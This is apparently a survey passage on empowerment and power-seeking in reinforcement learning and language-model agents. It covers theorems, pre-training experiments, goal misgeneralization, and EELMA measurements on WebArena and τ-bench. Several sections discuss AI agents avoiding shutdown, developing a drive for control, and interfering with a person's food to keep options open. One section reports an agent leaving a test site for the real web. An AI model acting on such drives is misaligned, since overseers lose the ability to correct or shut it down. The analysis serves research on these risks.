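The theorem also assumes that the rewards favour no part of the world in advance. Ji and colleagues relax this by letting the rewards vary more in some directions than in others, where a direction is a pattern of rewards across states. The guarantee is then proportional to the standard deviation in the direction where rewards vary least, so it is zero if there is any direction in which they don't vary.

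The actual gain can also be zero. For the K skills that lead to K different end points, this happens if each task gives the same reward at all K end points, or if the only reward is for time spent at the start, which every skill leaves after one step. In both cases all the skills earn the same reward, so the agent gains nothing from having a choice. Its empowerment is still γ log K, which grows without limit as K increases.

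The two starts with different numbers of end states are a less extreme example. If the rewards vary only among the three end states of the second start, an agent that goes to the first start for its higher empowerment can no longer affect its reward. The same thing happens when a machine gives a person more control over things that are irrelevant to their goals.

This is a serious problem for the idea that empowerment measures preparedness, because real tasks are rarely spread evenly over everything an agent can do. A device that could set 100 on-off lights in any pattern would give its owner 100 bits of one-step empowerment but would not help them open a bottle of wine. Ji and colleagues conclude that empowerment alone gives no indication of which kinds of control will be rewarded, so an agent that maximises it can ignore skills it will need.

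### How to behave before the reward is known

Eysenbach and colleagues asked which behaviour an agent should start with so that it has to change that behaviour as little as possible when the reward arrives.

An agent can learn a set of skills by maximising mutual information and then pick the best one, but that skill will often fall short of the best possible policy. Every skill learned this way is optimal for some reward function, but the skills must all have the same divergence from their average, which limits their number. Except in special cases, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, so enlarging the set beyond that would only produce duplicates. One example with three states has only two distinct skills. A world with N states can have as many as |A|ᴺ different optimal policies, where |A| is the number of actions. For a grid of 25 cells and five actions, the limits are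 25 skills and about 3 × 10¹⁷ policies.

The average of the skills turns out to be more useful. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that when the reward r arrives, the agent can move from its initial occupancy ρ to a new one, p, at a cost equal to D(p‖ρ). It also loses whatever reward it could have earned with the best occupancy but does not earn with p. The agent chooses p to make the total as small as possible:

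cost = minimum over p of [best achievable reward − reward of p + D(p‖ρ)].

They then look for the ρ that minimises this cost under the worst possible reward function. For any given ρ, the worst case is a reward whose best occupancy diverges most from ρ, and the cost equals that divergence. The best ρ is therefore the centre of the reachable set, which is also the average occupancy of the skills. At B, an agent that starts by making each colour a quarter of the time has a worst-case cost of 2 bits. Starting with 70 per cent red and 10 per cent of each other colour raises it to log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, and starting with red alone makes it infinite.

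This proves that learning skills through mutual information can prepare an agent for an unknown reward, but Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the method of adjustment is unrealistic because it lets the agent search directly among occupancies. A real agent has to change its policy and then find out, usually by trying it, which states the new policy visits.

The result also does not support waiting in an empowered state. The lowest worst-case cost equals the potential empowerment of the starting state, so it is higher where the agent has more control. In a dead end the cost is zero, because every policy earns the same reward and there is nothing to adjust. Eysenbach and colleagues measure losses against the best reward available from the agent's current state, so being in a dead end does not count as a loss. Their theorem is about how to behave from a given state, while Ji and colleagues'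 theorem is about the reward that a state makes possible.

### Training on empowerment before the task

*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, by Schneider, Krug and colleagues, tests whether first training an agent to seek empowerment helps it learn a later task. The agent can move in four directions or wait in a grid with walls. Episodes last 32 steps, and each task rewards the agent for reaching one particular cell.

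To avoid choosing a single horizon, Schneider and colleagues add the empowerment at many horizons together, with each further step counting for a little less:

discounted empowerment of s = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

Schneider and colleagues set λ to 0.95 and summed over horizons up to the length of an episode. They first trained an agent with this total as its reward, then continued training the resulting policy on the real task. They compared this agent with one that learned the task from scratch.

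The comparison was repeated with several standard learning algorithms. REINFORCE adjusts a policy directly according to the returns it receives, and its results vary greatly between batches of experience. Adding a baseline or a critic, which estimates how good each situation is, makes learning steadier. PPO adds further safeguards, and DQN learns the value of each action instead of learning a policy directly.

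| Algorithm | Input and tasks | Effect of pre-training on empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, with or without a baseline | The agent's position; separate training for every goal | Learned from less data |
| Actor-critic | The same | Learned from less data, by a smaller margin |
| PPO | Pictures showing agent and goal; random goals | No clear improvement |
| DQN | The same | Learned faster and finished somewhat better |

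Schneider and colleagues trained REINFORCE and the actor-critic method on every possible goal, with 835 runs for each algorithm, and used six random seeds for PPO and DQN. The paper reports learning curves but does not summarise the advantage as a single number. In a version where the agent slipped sideways 20 per cent of the time, REINFORCE again learned from less data after pre-training, this time on five-step empowerment. Fixed horizons that were too short or too long helped less than discounted empowerment, and the exact value of λ made little difference.

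Another experiment compared having control with using it. One agent learned to seek out highly empowered cells. A second learned to exercise its control wherever it was, by choosing actions with the probabilities that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds when it calculates empowerment. This policy is close to the starting behaviour that Eysenbach and colleagues recommend. Both agents learned their tasks from less data than an untrained agent, and the one that sought empowered cells did best.

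These results support the hypothesis, but the conditions favoured empowerment. Every cell was a possible goal and all counted equally, so no kind of control was useless. The pre-trained REINFORCE agents had also taken 16 million steps in the grid before starting a task, as many as they then took to learn it, while the agents they were compared with had taken none. Some of the advantage may come from having learned to move around the walls, which practice with curiosity or random goals could also teach. Schneider and colleagues did not compare empowerment with other kinds of pre-training. They suggest that empowerment pre-training steadies learning much as a critic does. This would explain why PPO, which already has a critic, gained so little.

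The experiment also doesn't test where an agent should wait before it knows its goal. The agent learns its task between episodes, then returns to a starting position and keeps only its policy. A closer test would reveal the goal to the agent partway through an episode and measure how quickly the agent reached it from wherever empowerment had led it.

Pre-training can also teach an agent what to pay attention to. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, found that descriptions of the world learned through empowerment improved performance on later tasks, especially when the observations contained noise or distractions. According to the abstract, this is because these descriptions leave out features that are irrelevant to control. Leaving them out helps when they are noise, such as static on a screen. It could do harm when the agent needs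 to know about something it cannot influence, such as a sign showing which of two doors leads to the reward.

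## Does training on many tasks select for empowerment?

The agents that Schneider and colleagues pre-trained went to empowered cells because empowerment was their reward. Most agents get no such reward. Their designers train them on a large number of tasks and score them only on how well they do those tasks. Control over the future helps with many tasks, so this training might still produce an agent that seeks empowerment, although nobody asked for one. The argument has four premises:

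1. In training, the agent makes some important choices before it learns its task.
2. The average reward over tasks then scores those choices by how much the agent can achieve once it does learn its task.
3. The states that score well are also highly empowered.
4. Learning turns this into a preference for empowered states, which the agent keeps when it meets new tasks.

Premise 2 follows from how rewards add up, given a few assumptions. Whether the other premises hold depends on the world, the tasks and the learning algorithm.

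### Choices that come before the task

Household robots often have to act without knowing what comes next. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, describe a robot that has to clear a plate off a dining table. The quickest solution is to put the plate on the desk, but that gets in the way of later jobs. The kitchen sink is a better place if somebody is likely to want clean dishes. Their planner therefore looks for the final state s with the lowest value of

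cost of finishing the current task in s + Σ p(τ) × (cost of task τ from s),

where the sum runs over the possible next tasks τ. A robot with no current task has only the sum to minimise, and Dhakal and colleagues call this preparation. They tested the planner in simulated block worlds with 20 to 25 possible tasks each. It lowered the total cost by 5 per cent compared with a planner that took each task in isolation, and by 11 per cent when the robot could also arrange the blocks in advance.

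Dhakal and colleagues wrote the task distribution by hand and trained a neural network to predict the expected cost, so the robot did not discover the value of preparation by trial and error. The savings still show that the state in which an agent waits can matter, provided the world carries over from one task to the next. But training programs commonly reset the world after each task. The plate goes back to the table, and an agent that left it on the desk is no worse off in the next task. Training then gives the agent no reason to prepare, however useful preparation would be in a real house.

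The result also depends on whose tasks count, because a robot that prepares only for its own tasks leaves avoidable costs for the others. *Courteous Anticipation* (2026) compares three planners for robots that share a building: one that ignores future tasks, one that considers only the robot's own future tasks, and one that also considers the other robots' tasks. In a home with two robots, the third planner's total cost was 10.4 per cent lower than the first's and 4.5 per cent lower than the second's. In a restaurant with three robots, the reductions were 20.5 and 6.7 per cent.

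### Splitting the return at the announcement

If the agent learns its task at step t, its return splits into two parts there:

return = (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁) + γᵗ × (return from sₜ onwards).

Before step t the agent cannot respond to the task, because it does not know it. The probability of ending up in any particular state sₜ is therefore the same whichever task is coming. Averaged over tasks, the second part for a given sₜ is

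γᵗ × Σ p(R) Vᵖ(sₜ, R), summed over the possible tasks R,

where Vᵖ(s, R) is the return that the agent's present policy earns from state s on task R. Training that raises the average return favours early choices that make the two parts together as large as possible. If the agent does every task perfectly once it knows it, the sum becomes the average optimal value of sₜ, the quantity behind POWER.

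The derivation assumes that the agent's behaviour does not affect which task it gets. It also assumes that the learning algorithm credits choices made before the task is announced with the reward earned afterwards. An algorithm that scores each stage separately does not do this, so it gives the agent no reason to prepare.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) adds a term like this to an agent's reward by hand, to stop the agent from doing unnecessary damage. The agent has a current task, and an unknown second task will follow in the same world without a reset. The agent gets a bonus for how easily it could reach each possible goal state next, with all goals equally likely. A goal n steps away is worth γⁿ, and an unreachable goal is worth nothing. With γ = 0.9, a goal three steps away is worth 0.73. An agent that breaks a vase loses the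 bonus for every future task that needs the vase.

The bonus also gave the agent a reason to interfere with others. If a person is about to eat some food, later tasks that involve the food will become impossible, so the agent gets a larger bonus by taking the food away. In a small grid world, the agent did interfere. Krakovna and colleagues stopped this by limiting the credit for each goal to what the agent would have received if it had done nothing. Ordinary training on many tasks has no such limit, so the agent's later reward counts in full even when the agent secures it by interfering.

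### What a versatile position costs

In the example with positions A, B and C, the agent chooses where to wait and then learns which of four equally likely colours will earn a reward of 1. Now suppose that waiting at C subtracts 0.1 from the reward, waiting at B subtracts 0.35, and waiting at A subtracts nothing. The table gives the average reward at each position after these deductions, for this case and some variations.

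| Training set-up | A | B | C | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours, announced late | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.6 | B |
| Four colours, announced late, B costs 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | C |
| Red or blue, announced first | 1 | 0.65 | 0.6 | A |
| Green or yellow, announced first | 0 | 0.65 | 0.6 | B |
| Only red and blue, announced late | 1 | 0.65 | 0.6 | A |

With the original costs, training for average reward leads the agent to B, which is also the most empowered position. If B's cost rises by 0.1, training leads the agent to C, the least empowered of the three, even though the buttons are unchanged and B still has 2 bits of empowerment to C's 0.64. Before costs, B is worth 0.3 more than C, so training favours B over C only while B's extra cost is below 0.3. Someone who saw only the agent trained with the original costs could easily conclude that it seeks empowerment.

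The agent's choice also depends on when it learns the colour. If it knows the colour before it chooses, it goes straight to A for red or blue and accepts the penalty for going to B only when it needs green or yellow. Its average reward rises from 0.65 to 0.825, and it passes up the most empowered position on half its tasks. An agent that only has to make red or blue always goes to A, even when it learns the colour late, because B's two extra buttons don't help it.

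Turner and colleagues found that the better action can depend on whether an agent learns the rewards before or after it acts, even when no position carries a penalty. In one of their small worlds, where every state has its own random reward, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. A patient agent that has to act before it learns the rewards does better with the first action. For an agent that already knows the rewards, the second action is optimal under two thirds of reward functions, because going through the state with higher POWER is usually a detour. A state can have high POWER because it is much better for a minority of tasks.

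The figures in the table are for an agent that has finished learning, and the positions rank differently early in training. Suppose an agent responds correctly to the colour on a fraction c of its tries and otherwise presses a button at random. Random pressing earns 0.25 before costs at all three positions, so a beginner does best at A, which is free. C becomes the best position once c passes 0.5, and B overtakes it once c passes 0.83. An agent that settles at A early and rarely tries the other positions may never get good enough at using B to find out that B is better. Even a skilled agent would need a few hundred tries at C to be reasonably sure that B is better, because B beats C by only 0.05 on average, while a single try at C brings either 0.9 or −0.1.

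Training therefore selects for net value on the training tasks, as far as the agent has learned to obtain it. This resembles selecting for empowerment if the task comes late, the tasks are spread evenly over the outcomes the agent can control, those outcomes are reliable, and the agent gives up little by moving to a more versatile position. Many of the grid worlds in which empowerment did well meet all of these conditions. The guaranteed gain that Ji and colleagues proved does not rank states, so the conditions are still needed.

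### Agents that get their task in the prompt

Many of today's agents are language models that browse the web, write code or operate other software. People usually give such an agent its task in the prompt, the text that starts a session, so the announcement comes at step 0. No part of the return comes before the announcement, and training scores every action by how it affects a task the agent already has. An agent with a long task may still collect tools or passwords, since it cannot foresee everything the task will require. But the value of these resources depends on that task, not on a range of other tasks the agent might have been given.

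An unclear prompt brings back some of the pressure to keep options open. Suppose a prompt means red with probability p and green otherwise, and the agent learns which only after choosing a position. With the original costs, the average reward is p at A, 0.65 at B and 0.6 at C. The agent should choose B if p is below 0.65 and A if it is above.

An agent that can ask what the prompt means has less need for B. It can go to A for red and to B for green, which brings an average of 0.65 + 0.35p minus the penalty for asking. When red and green are equally likely, asking is better than waiting at B if the penalty is less than 0.175. An agent that can ask questions with a small penalty therefore has little reason to give anything up for versatility, at least when somebody is there to answer.

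Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant that has to book a flight for Alice. The choices range from nine hours for $1 to one hour for $9. Alice has asked for the shortest flight but usually buys cheap ones, so the assistant should check with her before it books. They don't want every uncertainty to stop work, though. A household robot should not have to learn how its owners like their walls painted before it can bake a cake. Their rule lets an agent start on a plan with large consequences and penalises only the particular action that would put a possible goal out of reach. The penalty for an action is

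average over possible rewards of max(value after doing nothing − value after the action, 0).

It counts only losses, so the agent has a reason to keep the options it has but not to acquire new ones.

Later instructions can have a similar effect to an unclear prompt if the results of one task remain when the next arrives. In *No Reset* (2026), language-model agents worked without resets through a series of tasks from two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 for digital assistants and SWE-Bench Pro for programming. Some models became less accurate, and all changed how they divided their effort. Agents saved work by reusing scripts and earlier knowledge, but they also carried unchecked assumptions from one task into the next. Training in such sessions narrowed the gap in accuracy, and the improvement transferred to other kinds of tasks.

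Training without resets comes closer to the conditions the argument depends on. But a script written for one job can be useful for the next even if the agent never planned for a next job, so reusing scripts is not evidence of preparation. Training would select for preparation only if success on a later task raised the score of choices the agent made during an earlier one.

### Retargetable training and leftover goals

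Turner and colleagues' theorems about power-seeking apply to optimal policies. Two later papers address whether agents that are not optimal, or that learn goals of their own, would also seek power. Their results do not prove that training on many tasks produces a lasting preference for control, though they are easy to misread that way.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. In a simplified Pac-Man, the player can die at once, or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and a player that maximises utility dies under two of them and survives under four. Whenever death has the highest utility, swapping its utility with that of either fruit makes survival the best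 choice.

They call a procedure retargetable if such swaps exist. It is n-retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if every setting that leads to the first set has n rearrangements that lead to the second, none of them shared with another such setting. So among all rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many lead to the second set as to the first. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

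Turner and Tadepalli connect the retargetability of a training process to power-seeking in the policies it produces. They illustrate the connection with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player starts in a room with a key and has to leave the room to find a sword. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no change of reward can retarget it to the sword. An algorithm that explores further will fetch the sword if the sword is worth more than the key. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable, and so to produce agents that seek power under most reward functions.

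"Most" here refers to a count of rearrangements. People who write reward functions do not choose among rearrangements at random, so the count is not the probability that a real agent will seek power. The theorem also compares separate agents, each trained from the start for its own reward. These agents may all stay alive for different reasons, without any of them valuing survival or control for its own sake. Turner and Tadepalli's examples include a player that ignores utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random. It survives two times in three and satisfies the definition, although it has no preferences. As Turner and Tadepalli point out, the idea that advanced agents would develop internal goals that vary with their reward is speculation.

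Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from that idea. They assume the agent learns a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were optimal. They then put the agent in a new state, from which it cannot reach any state it visited in training, and give it the option to shut itself down.

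The agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states again and again. The proof pairs up goals:

1. Take a compatible goal under which the agent shuts down, and a state that it could revisit instead. If the discounted number of visits to that state is more than one, shutdown must have the higher reward, or the agent would not have chosen it.
2. Swap the two rewards. The agent now prefers to stay on and keep returning to the other state.
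3. The new goal is still compatible with training, because the agent never visited either state in training.

If there are n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n partners that do not, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine states, that is 90 per cent. The condition on visits is not hard to meet, since at γ = 0.9 any state that the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in meets it.

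The proof requires a finite world, rewards that are never negative and a high discount factor. To turn the fraction of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar also make the strong assumption that training picks the agent's goal at random from the compatible set. Training places no limits on the rewards of states that the agent never visited, so the result for those states would be the same without any training. The result therefore shows that training may fail to remove a tendency to avoid shutdown, but leaves open whether training on many tasks creates one.

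The goals that neural networks learn do not seem to be random either. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end fit the training equally well, but repeated training runs consistently produced agents that ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn whichever goal is simpler or brings more frequent feedback. To predict whether training produces a preference for control, we therefore have to consider how easy that preference is to learn, as well as how many goals are compatible with it.

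### Hedge or drive

An agent may go to B because it has worked out, from the tasks and the costs, that B has the best average reward. This is a hedge. It may also go there because it has come to value the control that B offers, whatever the tasks. This is a drive, and an agent that has one acts as if it were maximising

reward + w × empowerment,

where w is the amount of reward it would give up for one extra bit.

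With four colours, a late announcement and the original costs, B has both the highest reward and the most bits, so the agent goes there whether w is 0 or 100. Both agents earn the same reward, so training does not favour the hedge over the drive. When B costs 0.45, any w above about 0.04 is a disadvantage, because the agent goes to B instead of C and loses 0.05 per episode. The costs in training therefore limit how strong a drive can be before training starts to weaken it.

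Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent can keep pursuing something after it stops being useful. In their game Keys and Chests, an agent moves through a maze collecting keys, each of which can open one chest. Only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only displayed its inventory.

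So an agent can learn to pursue a means for its own sake. But this agent pursued keys, which are easy to recognise and had been useful in every training level. Control in general has no fixed appearance, so it might be much harder for a network to learn as a goal. The experiment makes a drive for control more plausible without showing that one would develop.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when training permits such a mistake. Let α be the fraction of training levels in which the intended goal and the mistaken one call for different behaviour. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent with the mistaken goal loses at most α on average, even if it fails in all of those levels. A learning algorithm that stops within ε of the best average return can therefore produce an agent with the mistaken goal whenever α ≤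 ε.

The same reasoning applies to a drive for control. If red is announced first in 1 per cent of the training episodes, an agent with a strong drive still goes to B in those episodes and loses 0.35 each time. Its average loss over all episodes is only 0.0035, which a learning algorithm could easily fail to correct.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid games. In their version of Keys and Chests, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests. Ordinary training produced an agent that opened chests properly only once about 10 per cent of levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. In another game, a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish. Ordinary training taught it to do so when the cheese was away from the dish in just 1 per cent of levels.

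One possible remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best possible return. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in the levels that expose the mistake, so those levels come up more often. The most flexible version of this method worked well when a program calculated the best possible return exactly, even if only one in 100,000 of the original levels distinguished the two goals. In Keys and Chests, however, the method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best return from experience.

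An experimenter can test for a drive directly by announcing red before the agent chooses and seeing whether it still goes to B. The announcement makes B's versatility useless for the task. B must keep its four working buttons, because disconnecting them would reduce its empowerment to zero, and even an agent that valued control would have no reason to go there. A hedging agent will go to A, but an agent with a drive will go to B if w is greater than B's cost, because B offers one bit more than A. The experimenter can measure w by lowering the cost in small steps until the agent switches to B.

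An agent might also go to B out of habit, because B was the right place to go in training. Swapping the buttons at A and B would distinguish habit from the other two explanations. The table shows where each kind of agent would go if all positions were almost free.

| Test | Hedge | Drive for control | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red announced first | A | B | B |
| Colour announced late, buttons at A and B swapped | A, which now has four buttons | A, which now has four buttons | B, which now has two |

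For the first test to work, the agent must know that the announcement is final. If it thinks the colour might still change, going to B is still a sensible hedge. It could learn that the announcement is final from training episodes in which the colour is announced first, but an agent with a drive loses reward in those episodes. Training on too many of them would remove the drive the experimenter is looking for.

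Inspecting an agent's value estimates is not a safe substitute for watching what it does. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with one network that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated how good each situation was. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent stood at the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, and kept moving away from the place its critic rated most highly.

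## Empowerment measured in agents and people who were not trained for it

An experimenter can swap the buttons at A and B, but most agents work in worlds that are harder to rearrange. For websites and customer-service systems, researchers have instead recorded what agents do and estimated how much control they exercise. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner did this for agents built on language models. They hypothesised that effective empowerment is a proxy for general ability, meaning average performance over many goals. If so, developers could compare agents without writing new test tasks each time, and might notice abilities that no existing test covers.

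### Estimating empowerment from text

Song and colleagues measure how much a single action reveals about the state a random number of steps later, beyond what the present state already reveals, and average this over the states the agent visits. They do not maximise over other ways of behaving, so the result is effective empowerment.

In a small game, a program can count how often each action led to each later state. Counting breaks down with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state but look like two different ones. Their algorithm, EELMA, avoids counting:

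1. A pretrained language model turns each observation and action into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A small network shortens the list to 32 numbers.
2. A first score rates how well a later observation o₊ fits the present observation o and the action a. Training raises the score for observations that really did follow, compared with observations picked at random from other episodes.
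3. A second score, trained in the same way, rates how well o₊ fits the present observation alone.
4. The program subtracts the second score from the first and averages the result over the recorded steps.

After ideal training, the two scores are log [p(o₊|o,a)/p(o₊)] and log [p(o₊|o)/p(o₊)]. Subtracting the second from the first cancels p(o₊), the overall frequency of the later observation, and leaves log [p(o₊|o,a)/p(o₊|o)]. The average of this difference is the information that the action provides about the later observation, given the current one. Suppose a checkout page makes up 10 per cent of all later observations, 20 per cent of those that follow a product page, and 80 per cent of those that follow a click on "buy" there. The scores are log₂ 8 = 3 and log₂ 2 = 1, so the difference for this observation is 2 bits.

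Each score comes from a lower bound on information, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. In one grid-world comparison, EELMA's average was 0.149 bits, while counting gave 0.134. Some of its estimates for particular actions are negative, although the true quantity cannot be.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA in two games where empowerment can be calculated by counting. In Gridworld, an agent must reach a random cell among boxes, some of which it can push. In the Tower of Hanoi, it must move four disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the counted values. When another language model reworded the observations, counting in Gridworld was typically off by 0.30 bits and EELMA by 0.05. Results for the Tower of Hanoi were more mixed. EELMA again had the smaller error in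 one test, but in another the rewording lowered its average estimate from 0.223 to 0.025 bits, when the correct value was about 0.295. Asking a language model to rate empowerment worked much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave values 10 to 25 times too high, even with the definition and the transition statistics in its prompt.

### Better agents usually exercise more control

In both games, effective empowerment rose and fell with the average discounted reward. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Showing the agent its last three responses instead of none raised empowerment from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had higher empowerment than GPT-4o-mini. Larger Qwen2.5 models also had higher empowerment than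 smaller ones, but size had no clear effect among Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2 models. All these models are far weaker than the best current ones.

The games also show that agents can exercise less control than is available to them. With more boxes or disks but the same rules, effective empowerment fell further below the maximum that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm found, and reward fell too.

The results are less clear on realistic tasks. In WebArena, agents use copies of real websites for tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. The table shows estimated empowerment in bits, then average discounted reward, for the three OpenAI models among the four tested.

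| Website | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (software projects) | 0.42; 0.032 | 0.51; 0.063 | 0.38; 0.035 |
| Reddit (discussion) | 0.42; 0.015 | 0.71; 0.054 | 0.39; 0.032 |
| Shop administration | 0.36; 0.046 | 0.46; 0.069 | 0.36; 0.060 |
| Shopping | 0.50; 0.070 | 0.69; 0.066 | 0.55; 0.059 |

Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on the first three sites and no clear relationship on the fourth, where they suspect reasoning about prices was the bottleneck. The high correlations depend heavily on GPT-4o, which ranks first in both empowerment and reward on all three sites. On GitLab and Reddit, GPT-4o-mini has more empowerment than o3 but gets less reward. When they pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. Even if the 16 points were independent, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time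 in seven.

The choice of performance measure also matters. Across the four sites, o3 completed 99 of 655 tasks and GPT-4o completed 92, yet GPT-4o had more empowerment on every site. GPT-4o also earned more discounted reward, because it generally needed fewer steps. Effective empowerment therefore seems to track how quickly an agent completes tasks more closely than whether it eventually completes them.

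The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the Reddit tasks but had about as much empowerment there as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 episodes, it left the test copy of Reddit and went to outside websites, most often the real Reddit. It controlled which pages it reached, but those pages were no use for its task.

A similar problem appeared when Song and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a customer-service test. On airline tasks, where the models succeeded 28 to 34 per cent of the time, empowerment rose with model size from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and reward rose too. On retail tasks, where they succeeded only 3 to 7 per cent of the time, empowerment fell with model size. The smaller models invented many invalid commands, each of which produced its own error message, and EELMA counted these messages as different outcomes. An agent can therefore score well without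 getting anything done.

Simpler measures did no better than empowerment. Across the six combinations of model and domain in τ-bench, empowerment had a correlation of 0.71 with reward, while the variety of states an agent visited had a correlation of −0.71. So empowerment is a useful rough check on ability when the agents are at least somewhat competent and their actions bear on the task, but otherwise it is a poor substitute for task results.

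### A password and what follows from it

Song and colleagues also used EELMA to look for pivotal actions. They changed the shop administration site so that agents had to find a username and password on another page and log in before starting their task. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step, and on none of 20 when it could not. GPT-4o-mini failed all 182 of its attempts.

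EELMA's empowerment estimates averaged 0.27 bits when agents typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when they typed invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a correct username achieves nothing without the password. Typing the username or password earned no reward, so EELMA identified an important action that nobody had labelled, which could be useful for monitoring agents.

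But a high estimate means only that an action changes what comes later, not that the agent has more options afterwards. An agent that deleted its own account could score as highly as one that logged in, since the pages it saw next would also be distinctive. To tell the two apart, a monitor would have to compare the agent's potential empowerment before and after the action.

The login also does not show that the agent wanted access. The agent needed access to do its assigned job, and the standard WebArena prompt gives the address of the page with the passwords.

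### Competence or a wish for control

The correlations are hard to interpret as evidence about motives because they all come from agents that were given goals. An agent at position B that makes whichever colour a user asks for has 2 bits of effective empowerment if users ask for all four equally often, and none if they only ask for red. The agent is equally skilled in both cases and has no interest in control in either, so the difference comes from what users ask for.

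The theory behind the hypothesis has the same structure. Song and colleagues adapt a proof by Myers and colleagues, which assumes that the agent pursues its reward R in a roughly rational way. In the limit of a very long horizon, the agent's actions are then connected to the distant future only through R, so

I(actions; future state) ≤ I(actions; R).

Under these assumptions, an agent can have high effective empowerment only if its actions reveal a lot about the goal it is pursuing. The proof does not cover an agent that ignores its goals in order to gain control.

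Reasoning, memory and a better model all make an agent more competent, so they would raise effective empowerment even if they did not affect its motives. Song and colleagues write that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent seeks power. Similarly, Ji and colleagues needed a separate policy in SEE to seek empowered states.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a similar step in arguments about advanced AI. Many of these arguments start from the claim that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and conclude that agents with such goals will pursue power. That conclusion needs evidence of its own, because showing that power would raise an agent's chance of achieving a goal does not show that the agent will pursue power.

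A change to the login experiment could test for a drive, as announcing red first would at positions A and B. The experimenter would give the agent a job that it can finish in the public part of the shop, tell it that no other job will follow, and leave the administrator's password where it can find it. The experimenter could then make logging in take more steps and record how many the agent is willing to take. To rule out habit, a second group of agents should do the same job with a password that opens nothing new.

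### What people choose to make

Human players offer a different kind of evidence because researchers can observe them when nobody has assigned them a goal. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29,493 people playing *Little Alchemy 2*, who tried almost 4.7 million combinations between them. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time, such as fire and earth to make lava. There are 720 elements to discover, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The average player tried 158 combinations and ended with 51 elements.

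Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help make. Clay and life make a human, which can help make 83 other elements, while space and life make an alien, which can help make only one. This measure is similar in idea to channel capacity, but it counts options instead of measuring bits.

Players do not know these numbers in advance and have to guess from what the words mean. To imitate such guesses, Brändle and colleagues trained two neural networks on word embeddings and parts of the game. One predicted whether a combination would work, and the other predicted what it would make. They then valued each combination at

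P(success) × Σ P(element) × (number of elements it can help to make).

A regression compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have made instead. Players were more likely to choose combinations with higher empowerment, with a coefficient of 0.38. The coefficient for trying elements the player had rarely used was 0.22. Players also strongly favoured elements they had just used, partly because the game leaves these on the screen, but accounting for this preference did not weaken the effect of empowerment.

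Combinations that fail have no empowerment, so players who only wanted their next attempt to work would also seem to prefer empowering combinations. Brändle and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, matching successful choices with successful alternatives and failures with failures. The coefficient for empowerment fell to 0.08, which was still clearly above zero, but the drop suggests that much of the original effect came from players expecting success. The two coefficients are not strictly comparable, because the matched analysis used the true values instead of the networks' predictions. Two other patterns also favour empowerment. Players tended to use a new element immediately if it had many uses, and they were more likely to keep playing after making such elements.

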